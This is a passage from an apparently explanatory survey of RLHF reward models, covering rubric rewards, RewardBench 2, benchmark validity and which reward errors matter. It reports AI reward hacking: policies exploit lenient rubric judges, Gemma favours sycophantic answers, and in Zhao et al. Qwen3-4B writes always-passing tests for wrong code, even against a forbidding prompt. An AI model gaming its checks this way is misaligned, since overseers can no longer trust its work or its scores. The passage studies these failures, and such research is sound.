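so that the chance of picking an answer was proportional to exp(reward) among the answers still available. With only two answers left, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. As human raters often do, Gemma favoured sycophantic answers, even though it had been given the rule against them. Like the imprints in *SEAL*, Gemma's weight may partly reflect a related feature, but the researchers could see it and change it.

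To test a change, they selected the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and trained the model to imitate it. They then asked the model to rate the same text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. A stronger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models, including on kinds of text that were not in the training data. Some difference remained, partly because the judge did not always recognise sycophancy.

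Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version that could not give an undesirable behaviour a positive weight or a desirable one a negative weight. The data still determined the size of each weight, and the results were broadly similar to those of the unconstrained version. If the data favour a positive weight on sycophancy, this constraint will usually set the weight to zero, which removes the bonus without adding a penalty. A developer who wants less sycophancy than the rankings imply still has to choose a penalty.

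The choice of criteria can also keep a policy from learning a bias in the preference data. In another experiment, the researchers altered job recommendations in that data to favour gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias, while those trained with the rubric changed little, with or without the sign constraint. The rubric could score whether a model treated men and women differently, but it had no criterion that directly rewarded the stereotypical choice. The comparison may somewhat overstate the rubric's advantage, because the rubric was also fitted to unaltered rankings from the other experiments.

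Explicit weights do not resolve conflicts between goals. Increasing the weight on helpfulness made all three models more helpful, but also more harmful in response to harmful requests. The experiments selected answers from a fixed pool, so they do not show how well the rubric would work under reinforcement learning, where the policy can search for new ways to satisfy it.

Rubrics can also help developers inspect an ordinary reward model. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write rubrics that would make an AI judge agree with OpenAI reward models. For one model, trained on ratings from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the rubric rewarded concrete deliverables "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. For another, which compared web pages, the rubric ranked visual layout above working buttons. *Discovering Implicit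 Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) looks for such preferences by analysing how a policy's behaviour changes during training. Neither method requires developers to suspect a particular bias first, whereas OpenAI searched for goblins because people had already noticed them.

### Do rubrics train better models?

Early results were encouraging. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric rewards with a judge that scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Their best method achieved relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The advantage was small when the judge without a rubric could see a reference answer. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) built checklists for 130,000 instructions and found gains on every instruction-following benchmark it tested.

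The HealthBench gain should be treated with some caution because GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), from the same company, Scale AI, later examined what a policy learns from that judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they calculated how often three stronger models unanimously rejected the credit the policy had newly earned on the rubric criteria.

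| Training judge | Medical: new credit rejected | Science: new credit rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% later | 63% at first, 75% later |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

Both judges made similar mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated or merely mentioned the right topic. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, so training can bring real improvement early and overoptimisation later.

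A better judge cannot correct an incomplete rubric. On medical questions, the three stronger models preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

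Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the criteria explain this result, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to avoiding faults or checking that claims were true. It is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could mislead. During training, the policy met more of the criteria that rewarded presence (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Its answers also became longer and contained more false claims.

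This evidence is correlational and comes from one training run per setting. AI judges rated overall quality, and they may dislike length more than people do. Even so, a higher score on a rubric-based benchmark is weak evidence of better answers if the benchmark has the same imbalance. HealthBench puts 76.1% of its weight on presence criteria, and the policy's HealthBench score kept rising under the stronger judge.

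The same study offers a warning sign that takes less compute than a panel of judges. The developer puts the rubric in the policy's prompt, samples answers, and measures how much less likely the policy would be to give those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the rubric score given by the stronger models peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. A developer can use the gap to decide when to stop training on a rubric, but not to check whether the rubric is complete.

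Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some criteria at each training step so that the policy cannot adapt to a fixed list, but this cannot penalise a fault that none of the criteria covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to study when a policy begins to exploit them.

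### Rewards that a program can check

The most explicit reward comes from a program, such as one that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs unit tests on code. Gunjal and colleagues treat this as a rubric with a single criterion and a weight of 1. No judge has to interpret the criterion, and flattery or length cannot change a wrong answer's score.

Even where such a check is possible, it may cover only part of what matters. Unit tests usually try a few inputs, so a program can pass them by handling only those inputs. They also do not measure whether other people can read or maintain the code. In mathematics, a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and a lucky guess. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that such rewards can encourage models to guess and then invent the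 reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) adds that a single reward at the end does not show which step of a long solution went wrong. Partial credit for steps gives more feedback, but the developer then has to decide what each step is worth.

Developers can combine checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which the combination did better than either alone. It also describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious steps in solutions a final-answer check would accept.

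The checking program can have a loophole. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that ran a test function but let the model write that function, so a function that tested nothing earned full marks. Training with GRPO raised accuracy on proper tests from 38.0% to 45.4%, but afterwards 49.8% of the model's answers paired a wrong solution with a test that always passed. The rate was 53.6% even under a system prompt that forbade this.

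Their penalty for changing the model's default behaviour cut the rate to at most 0.2% under all four prompts they tested, and accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%. An ordinary KL penalty also eliminated the trick, but accuracy was only 40.7%. Accuracy varied enough between runs that the difference may be due to chance. Neither penalty required anyone to find the loophole first, although the faulty grader would still have given full marks to any answer that used it.

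## RewardBench 2 and whether benchmark accuracy predicts the trained model

Researchers can also test reward models on questions with checkable answers. RewardBench 2, released in June 2025, is one of five standard benchmarks that Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used in *Diffusion Reward Models*.

### How RewardBench 2 works

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones. The reward model scores all four and earns a point only if the correct answer gets the highest score, so random guessing earns a point 25% of the time.

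One mathematics question in RewardBench 2 asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct answer calls it acute and scalene. The three wrong answers call it obtuse, one of them because "80° is greater than 90°". Suppose a reward model gives the correct answer 1.2 and the wrong ones 1.5, 0.7 and −0.4. It gets no credit because one wrong answer scored higher, although a test that compared the correct answer with each wrong one separately would have given it two points out of three. A reward model that scored the correct answer above each wrong one 88% of the time, independently, would put it first in only 68% of the sets of four.

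The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Its score combines two checks. Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose the seven colours score between 2 and 5, and the best wrong answer scores 1.5. The reward model passes the first check but fails the second, because the gap is 0.5 and the spread is 3. With β at 0.5, training on these scores would multiply the odds of the highest-scoring colour against the lowest-scoring one by e^6, or about 400, and the policy would lose most of its variety.

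| Domain | Prompts | Source of the labels | Score of the leading reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks the constraint | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote of models, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o with rubrics, then a manual check | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers respond to an altered prompt | 98.4 |
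| Ties | 102 | Written and checked by hand | 81.2 |

The overall score is the plain average of the six, so the 102 Ties questions count as much as the 495 on focus.

### What the answer key leaves out

About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots, so a reward model is less likely to have seen them in training. The answers are less natural. For many factuality questions, the researchers told a language model to insert subtle errors. Reward models detected these more easily than errors that models had made unprompted, but the researchers used them because there were too few unprompted errors to fill the domain.

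GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 supplied the factuality labels, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of questions on which the two models disagreed. This probably removed some wrong labels and some of the hardest questions, but it cannot catch errors that both models missed.

Malik and colleagues wanted objective labels, so they avoided matters of taste and left out safety categories where people disagree about the right behaviour. The benchmark therefore covers little of the work developers most need a reward model for, such as judging tone or personal advice. None of the six domains tests for flattery, so a reward model that favours it could still score well.

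### Scores and newer benchmarks in 2026

Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, where many had come close to the maximum. The highest score in the RewardBench 2 paper is 84.1, from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2. A year later, *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reached 85.0 with an AI judge that could consult a library of rubrics, checklists and checking tools. The judge scored 81.1 without the library and 86.0 with both the library and materials prepared for the individual questions.

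Progress on RM-Bench has been faster. The earlier leader did worse than guessing on the benchmark's hard pairs, but a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 trained on 40 million comparisons gets 93.5% of them right, according to figures reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

A reward model that scores well on one benchmark may not score well on another. Chen and colleagues also report results on IF-RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can rank several answers by how well they follow instructions. On a scale where 0 means no relation to the correct ranking and 1 means a perfect match, Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 0.13, compared with 0.51 for the general language model Gemini-3-Flash.

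Newer benchmarks cover narrower fields, including *LegalRewardBench* (2026) for law and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) for long research reports. *UXBench Pro* (2026) argues that the standard benchmarks measure correctness or usefulness for alignment, but not whether a reward model captures what different users want.

Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties subset and uses another 500 prompts to develop its method, so its results cover 1,263 of the 1,865 prompts.

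### Good at selection, poor at training

Malik and colleagues tested whether their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is in practice. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small model trained to imitate example answers, write 16 answers to each of a set of questions on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and following instructions. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each question. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87.

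This is a strong result, but the test conditions made it easier to get. The reward models ranged from very bad to very good, and it is easier to predict that a very bad one will choose badly than to predict which of two good ones will choose better. The researchers also used a weak model to write the answers, because stronger models were right so often that it mattered less which answer the reward model chose.

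In the second test, RewardBench 2 trained the same small model with PPO, separately with 17 of the reward models, and measured its average score on nine tasks. The model averaged 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three of the same kind, deliberately trained on reversed labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
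| Two built on Tulu, trained only on other prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine matched reward models, higher benchmark scores did not lead to better policies. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of all 17 made the best selections, but PPO training with it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. Without the three sabotaged reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is about −0.7.

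The negative correlation comes mostly from the reward models built on Llama Instruct. Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training, but that difference was enough to remove most of the benefit of PPO. The gap remained when the researchers changed the KL penalty. The Llama-based reward models also had the three highest scores on RM-Bench and the first RewardBench, so a developer would not have seen the problem on those benchmarks either.

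Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's data and settings to train a new reward model from the same lineage as the policy, rather than download the high-scoring model itself. The evidence comes from one small policy and three mismatched reward models. The researchers also report each policy's best checkpoint, which would hide any later decline from overoptimisation. A developer who trained for a fixed time might have seen larger differences among the nine matched reward models.

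### Why selection is easier to predict

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model in almost the same way as the benchmark does. In both, the reward model scores a small set of finished answers, and the result depends only on which one scores highest. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are, and it changes the answers that the reward model has to score.

Best-of-16 sampling and training differ in how they affect rare answers that the reward model overrates. If the policy gives a certain kind of bad answer once in 10,000 times, best-of-16 sampling would draw it on only about one prompt in 625, whereas training can make it the policy's usual answer. At the β of 0.05 used in the PPO experiment, a score half a point above the policy's other answers would be enough to make it the usual answer, if PPO reached the exact solution.

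The mismatch between base models may also matter because reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model or its relatives, as Malik and colleagues found in a separate test with 977 prompts. When all 16 answers come from one policy, this bias has little effect on their ranking. During training, it could make a Tulu policy write more like Llama Instruct without improving its answers. The researchers did not test this explanation.

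### When accuracy is the same but the policies differ

A more controlled experiment shows that accuracy can fail to predict the outcome even when all the reward models share a base model. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, reversing a different share of the labels for each one. They then treated each in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

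share achieved = (gold reward after training on the proxy − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward after training on the gold model − gold reward at the start)

If training on the gold model raises the gold reward from 0 to 2, and training on the proxy raises it to 1.5, the share is 0.75.

Accuracy on the first RewardBench had a correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty. So accuracy accounts for about 57% of the variation with best-of-n sampling and 41% with PPO. Some proxies with similar accuracy led to very different results.

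This would not happen if errors were simple noise. In the simplest model of overoptimisation, the share of a higher proxy score that reflects real quality is V/(V + E), where V and E are the variances of quality and error. Wen and colleagues solve the relationship between this share and accuracy numerically, but it also has an exact form:

V/(V + E) = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

By this formula, half of the apparent improvement is real at 75% accuracy, and about 90% is real at 90% accuracy. The formula also gives the same result for any two reward models with the same accuracy, but their results differed in the experiment, so some errors must have depended on the answers. The gold reward hardly declined with one gold model as best-of-n sampling became stronger, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as those used with the first.

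Wen and colleagues also looked for a test set that better predicts the trained policy's performance. Using the policy's own answers did not consistently help, and the quality of the answers mattered more. For best-of-n, the most informative comparisons were between middling and poor answers, while for PPO they were between good and middling ones. This fits the idea that training moves the policy into a range where the reward model has to tell good answers from slightly better ones. Collecting five answers per prompt instead of two improved the predictions slightly, but when the number of human comparisons was held constant, the extra answers gave no significant advantage for PPO.

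All ten reward models shared a base model and differed only in their reversed labels. Real reward models also differ in data, lineage and biases, so accuracy may predict even less about them.

### Real training and human votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses human judgments in place of the simulated gold reward. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena and 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that a program can mark right or wrong. To find out which of the benchmark's measures were useful, Frick, Li and colleagues trained a policy with each of nine popular reward models.

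For each of 8,000 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 answers. The answer the reward model scored highest became the chosen answer and one of the others the rejected answer, and the researchers used these pairs for DPO. They then put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena without revealing which was which, and collected 12,190 votes. The policies' ratings were close, ranging from 1172 to 1216, so users would prefer the best policy to the worst in about 56% of comparisons. The original model was rated 1178, and four policies scored slightly below it, though within the margin of error.

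Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of about 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. A reward model's accuracy at ranking whole chatbots against one another had almost no correlation with the outcome, and scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with it.

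These results are more encouraging than those of Malik and colleagues, but DPO used the reward models mainly to select answers. Each reward model scored the original model's answers once, and never scored the policy's answers as the policy changed. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model. Nine policies are also very few for comparing dozens of measures, because the highest of so many correlations is probably partly due to luck. Even a single measure chosen in advance would need a correlation of about 0.67 across nine policies to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

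### Two judges with the same score

Accuracy can also miss a complete failure. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI judges that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2, in pairs | Human votes from Frick's benchmark | Correct choices with the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% | 20–40% |
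| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% | 37–62% |

(The usual form of RewardBench 2 is harder. Chen and colleagues measured RRM-32B at 70.1 on it.)

Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO. The policy earned 1 point when the judge preferred its answer to one from another model, and lost 1 point otherwise. The reward rose steadily with both judges. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's average across eight tests of mathematics, science, coding, conversation and instruction following rose from 53.9 to 59.1, but with RRM-32B the policy's performance collapsed.

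The last column of the table suggests why. Gemini-3-Pro wrote a reference explanation for each comparison, then checked whether the judge had identified the same decisive difference. In one example, someone says their presentation went terribly, and the judge correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but because it uses bullet points. A benchmark counts this choice as correct, but a policy trained with the judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

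A stricter score counts a choice as correct only when the reason also matches. Its correlation with the training results was 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. Much of the difference comes from the one policy that collapsed. Among the other six policies, whose averages the paper lists, the correlation with the results is about 0.8 for ordinary accuracy on HelpSteer3 and about 0.9 for the stricter score. Still, a developer would want a benchmark to predict a collapse.

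Lai and colleagues then trained judges on the stricter score. Rewarding a 14-billion-parameter judge only for correct choices raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices with the wrong reason also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it for correct choices with matching reasons cut that share to 29.2%. A policy trained with this second judge averaged 61.7, versus 59.4 with the first.

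The method depends heavily on Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote or compiled the reference explanations and checked whether the judges' reasons matched them. Its assessments agreed well with those of human checkers, but on a sample of only 53 cases. A judge's written reason may also differ from what determined its choice. Ordinary reward models give no reasons, so developers need another way to find their harmful errors. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting each ranking error by the harm it would do in training. This usually predicts the result of training better than plain accuracy does, though sometimes still weakly.

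## Which reward errors matter for training

Ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair as one error, regardless of how much the error affects the policy. It also does not measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still train a policy slowly, and some ranking mistakes can speed up training.

### Perfect rankings and slow training

Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often. One reward model scores them 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, and another scores them 1, 0 and −1. Both rank the answers in the same order, so they have the same accuracy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare reward models by reward variance, the variance of the scores across the answers a policy gives to a prompt. Here the variances are 0.000067 and 0.67, a 10,000-fold difference.

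Policy gradient methods change an answer's probability according to how far its score is from the average, so scores that barely differ produce tiny updates. Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. This limit is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so it is about 22 times higher for the first reward model than for the second. The difference is larger with a KL penalty. With β at 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the best answer against the worst by 1.2 with the first set of scores and by about 485 million with the second.

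The researchers tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five learned reward models ranked pairs of the policy's own answers correctly only 59% to 66% of the time. The researchers made a sixth by dividing the true reward's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which kept every ranking correct but reduced the variance of the scores. Training on this sixth model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse through overoptimisation.

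Across the six reward models, the early gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The artificially flattened reward model accounts for some of this contrast, and in other versions of the experiment the correlation for variance was only 0.26 to 0.41. High variance also does not guarantee quality. In a separate test of four public reward models on six policies, one had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own score the most but never produced the largest gain in true quality.

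### What normalising the scores can fix

Developers often rescale scores before training, and the effect depends on which scores they rescale together. Razin and colleagues used one scale for each reward model across all prompts, which cannot correct for prompts where the scores are unusually close together. GRPO instead rescales scores within a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Both sets of scores in the example then become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the difference between the reward models disappears. The division would also have undone the artificial flattening in the experiment, but that experiment used RLOO, which lacks this step. The researchers ran GRPO only with the public reward models.

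The division enlarges errors as well as real differences. Suppose each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Real differences then account for more than 99% of the variance in the widely spaced scores but less than 3% in the closely spaced ones, yet GRPO gives both sets equal influence on the policy. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case in which seven of eight answers get the same score and the eighth scores slightly higher. The eighth then gets a normalised score of 2.47 and the others −0.35, however small the original difference. According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), the noise in the update grows in inverse proportion to the reward variance.

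Whether to divide therefore depends on how noisy the reward is. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that skipping the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry-style model, but made little difference with a sparse, noise-free reward. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) found that dividing within each prompt helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but at 7 billion parameters the alternatives were statistically indistinguishable.

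### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues sort reward errors by their effect on training. In the simplest case they analyse, each answer has its own logit, a number that determines its probability. Raising a logit by 1 multiplies the answer's odds against any other answer by e, or about 2.7. During training,

speed at which an answer's logit rises = its probability × (its score − the policy's average score)

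Training makes answers that score below average less likely, so exactly how low they score usually doesn't matter. But wrongly giving the best answer a low score does matter, because the policy needs to find that answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of rewards based on checks by a program or judge, reports that wrongly rejecting correct answers slows early learning and can lower the final result. In one case, a checker rejected answers in English and the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

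Errors on answers that the policy almost never gives are also harmless at first, because the low probability shrinks their effect. A rare, overrated answer took over the policy in the earlier examples because they used the exact solution, which describes where training would end, while this equation describes how the policy changes along the way. The proof that rare errors are harmless covers a limited training time. As that time grows, the answers have to be exponentially rarer for the guarantee to hold.

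More surprisingly, some errors help training. Shang and colleagues simulate a policy with five possible answers: a best one worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and three bad ones worth −1 each. In one version, the policy initially gives the best answer 5% of the time and the mediocre one 50% of the time. The table applies the equation to that starting point, first with correct scores and then with the mediocre answer wrongly scored −1.

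| Answer | Starting probability | Logit speed, correct scores | Logit speed, mediocre answer scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad answer | 15% | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With correct scores, the mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the best one's because the policy gives it more often. The best answer's probability falls at first, and training stalls. If the mediocre answer reaches 99.9% and the best one 0.1%, the best answer gains on it at a rate of only 0.0004. With the wrong score, only the best answer's logit rises, so the policy moves straight towards it.

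Choosing the reward with the higher initial variance would select the worse one for training here. The variance starts at 0.82 with the correct scores and 0.19 with the error, but with the correct scores it collapses once the mediocre answer dominates. A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. With β at 0.1, the exact solution for the correct scores gives the mediocre answer 58% of the time and the best one 42%, while the solution with the error gives the best answer almost every time.

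The same process can make an error harmful even when the best answer still has the highest score. If the answer scored 0.8 were worthless, the policy would stall on it. Developers who look only for bad answers with top scores would miss this error.

These results depend on several simplifications, including a single prompt, a simple kind of policy, exact updates and no KL penalty. The main theorem also assumes that raising one answer's logit has no direct effect on another's. In a real language model, learning to give a mediocre answer may make a similar but better one more likely, in which case a low score for the mediocre answer could do harm. With the rewards in the example, the formal proof also requires the best answer to start with a probability below about one in a million, but the simulations show the delay at starting probabilities of 5% to 15%, with longer delays at the lower ones.

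### Counting only errors that may do harm

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to modify ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a comparison as correct if the rejected answer scores below either the preferred answer or the policy's average score on that prompt. Suppose the preferred answer scores −0.5, the rejected one scores −0.2, and the policy's answers average 0.3. This comparison is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training should make both answers less common. If the rejected answer scored 0.6, the comparison would be an error under both measures.

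The researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward and repeating every run three times. They estimated the policy's average score on each prompt from ten answers. The rank correlations below, calculated from their listed results, compare each measure with the gain in true reward. The last column gives the share of the best available gain that a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model.

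| Policy | Rank correlation: ordinary → harm-aware | Gain lost: ordinary → harm-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 → 0.3 | 26% → 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 → 0.4 | 18% → 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 → −0.2 | 16% → 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 → 0.3 | 3% → 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy helped with the two Llama models but not with the others. For Qwen, the two measures were nearly identical, presumably because the untrained model's answers scored so low on average that few rejected answers scored lower. No correlation exceeded 0.4, and with 13 reward models a correlation would have to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Both measures did worse on RewardBench 2 than on prompts from the training set. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

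Low accuracy can still be a rough warning sign. *Checking the Checkers* describes work in which judges with 81% accuracy or less left the policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. Most of the reward models in the table's experiment fell between 78% and 86%, where other differences could easily matter more than accuracy.

### When partial credit slows learning

Deliberately rewarding partial success can also pull a policy toward mediocre answers. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb and making each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 point for following both and nothing otherwise.

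When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could teach the policy to follow only that one. The all-or-nothing reward could teach both in that case, but it succeeded in only about half the runs, and in the rest the policy learned neither. When the policy initially followed both instructions about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. The patterns were similar with two other language models.

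The all-or-nothing reward fails when complete success is too rare. Qwen wrote 96 answers to each prompt. If one answer in a thousand followed both instructions, only about 9% of groups would contain a success. Every answer in the other groups would get the same score, so Qwen would learn nothing from them. Earlier work cited in the paper suggests starting with partial credit in this case and switching to the all-or-nothing reward later. But with some other pairs of instructions, Qwen learned both quickly from partial credit, even though one was much easier at first.

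### Measuring the distance from the true reward

When researchers know the true reward, as in a game or simulation, they can compare a learned reward with it directly instead of training a policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the EPIC distance for this purpose. The calculation first removes constants and potential shaping, which don't affect the best policy, and puts both rewards on the same scale. If ρ is the correlation between the resulting rewards over a chosen set of situations, then

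EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree completely and 1 for exact opposites. The paper proves that the best policy for the learned reward falls short of the highest achievable true reward by at most a constant times this distance.

*STARC* (2023) points out that this guarantee limits the loss in absolute terms, but not as a share of the reward the agent could have gained or lost, and that a large EPIC distance doesn't guarantee that any policy will do badly. EPIC also takes too little account of which events are possible, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that it can be unreliable when the rewards cover physically impossible events.

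The STARC distances take into account how the environment works and give both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that if the distance is small, a policy that scores higher than another under the learned reward can't be much worse than it under the true reward. If the distance is large, there is at least one pair of policies where the much worse one scores higher under the learned reward.

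Chatbot developers seldom have a true reward for such a comparison. Even if they did, the EPIC guarantee could be too loose to help. When the comparison covers all situations equally, the guarantee's constant can grow with the number of possible answers, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 10^510 answers of 100 tokens.

These distances also compare only the rewards and don't measure how a particular policy would learn from them. The scores 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98 have an EPIC distance of 0 from the scores 1, 0 and −1, although a policy would learn far more slowly from the first set. In the simulation with five answers, the error that speeds up training still has a distance of about 0.41 if all the answers count equally.

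### The same reward model with different policies

A reward model's quality depends on the policy and the training method as well as on its scores. The clearest example in the experiment by Shang and colleagues is InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, a small public reward model that ranked 82.8% of the test pairs correctly whichever policy it was training. Of the 13 reward models, it produced the largest gain in true reward for OLMo and the worst result for the other three policies. After training with it, the smaller Llama model won only 0.9% of comparisons with its original version, as judged by a GPT model.

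Different versions of the same language model can also work best with different reward models. Razin and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B with each of four public reward models. A reward model that scored 74.5 on the first RewardBench worked best for the version they had taught to imitate example answers. The same reward model came last for Meta's own instruction-trained version, for which the best one scored 90.9.

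The best reward model also depends on the method it is used with. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n sampling, even if its scores are so close together that it would train a policy slowly with RLOO.

Testing on the policy's own answers gives more relevant evidence than a fixed benchmark, but it doesn't show how much the policy will improve. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used an answer key to compare two judges on all 25,600 answers that a policy wrote during each training run. The new judge's scores tracked the policy's true accuracy about twice as closely as the older judge's, and they stayed reliable as the answers changed. The policy improved less than this difference might suggest because neither judge gave it much to learn from in many groups of answers, so the new judge's better ranking affected only a minority of updates.

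## Why any measure of a reward model can itself be optimised

When a task has an answer key, researchers can check a reward model on every answer a policy produces. Tone and personal advice have no answer key, so researchers have to compare the reward model with some other score. If that score is better, a developer has good reason to train on it instead. It must then be checked against a third score, and the same reasoning applies again. This seems to mean that developers must always train on a reward they cannot properly check.

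### Evaluation metrics as rewards

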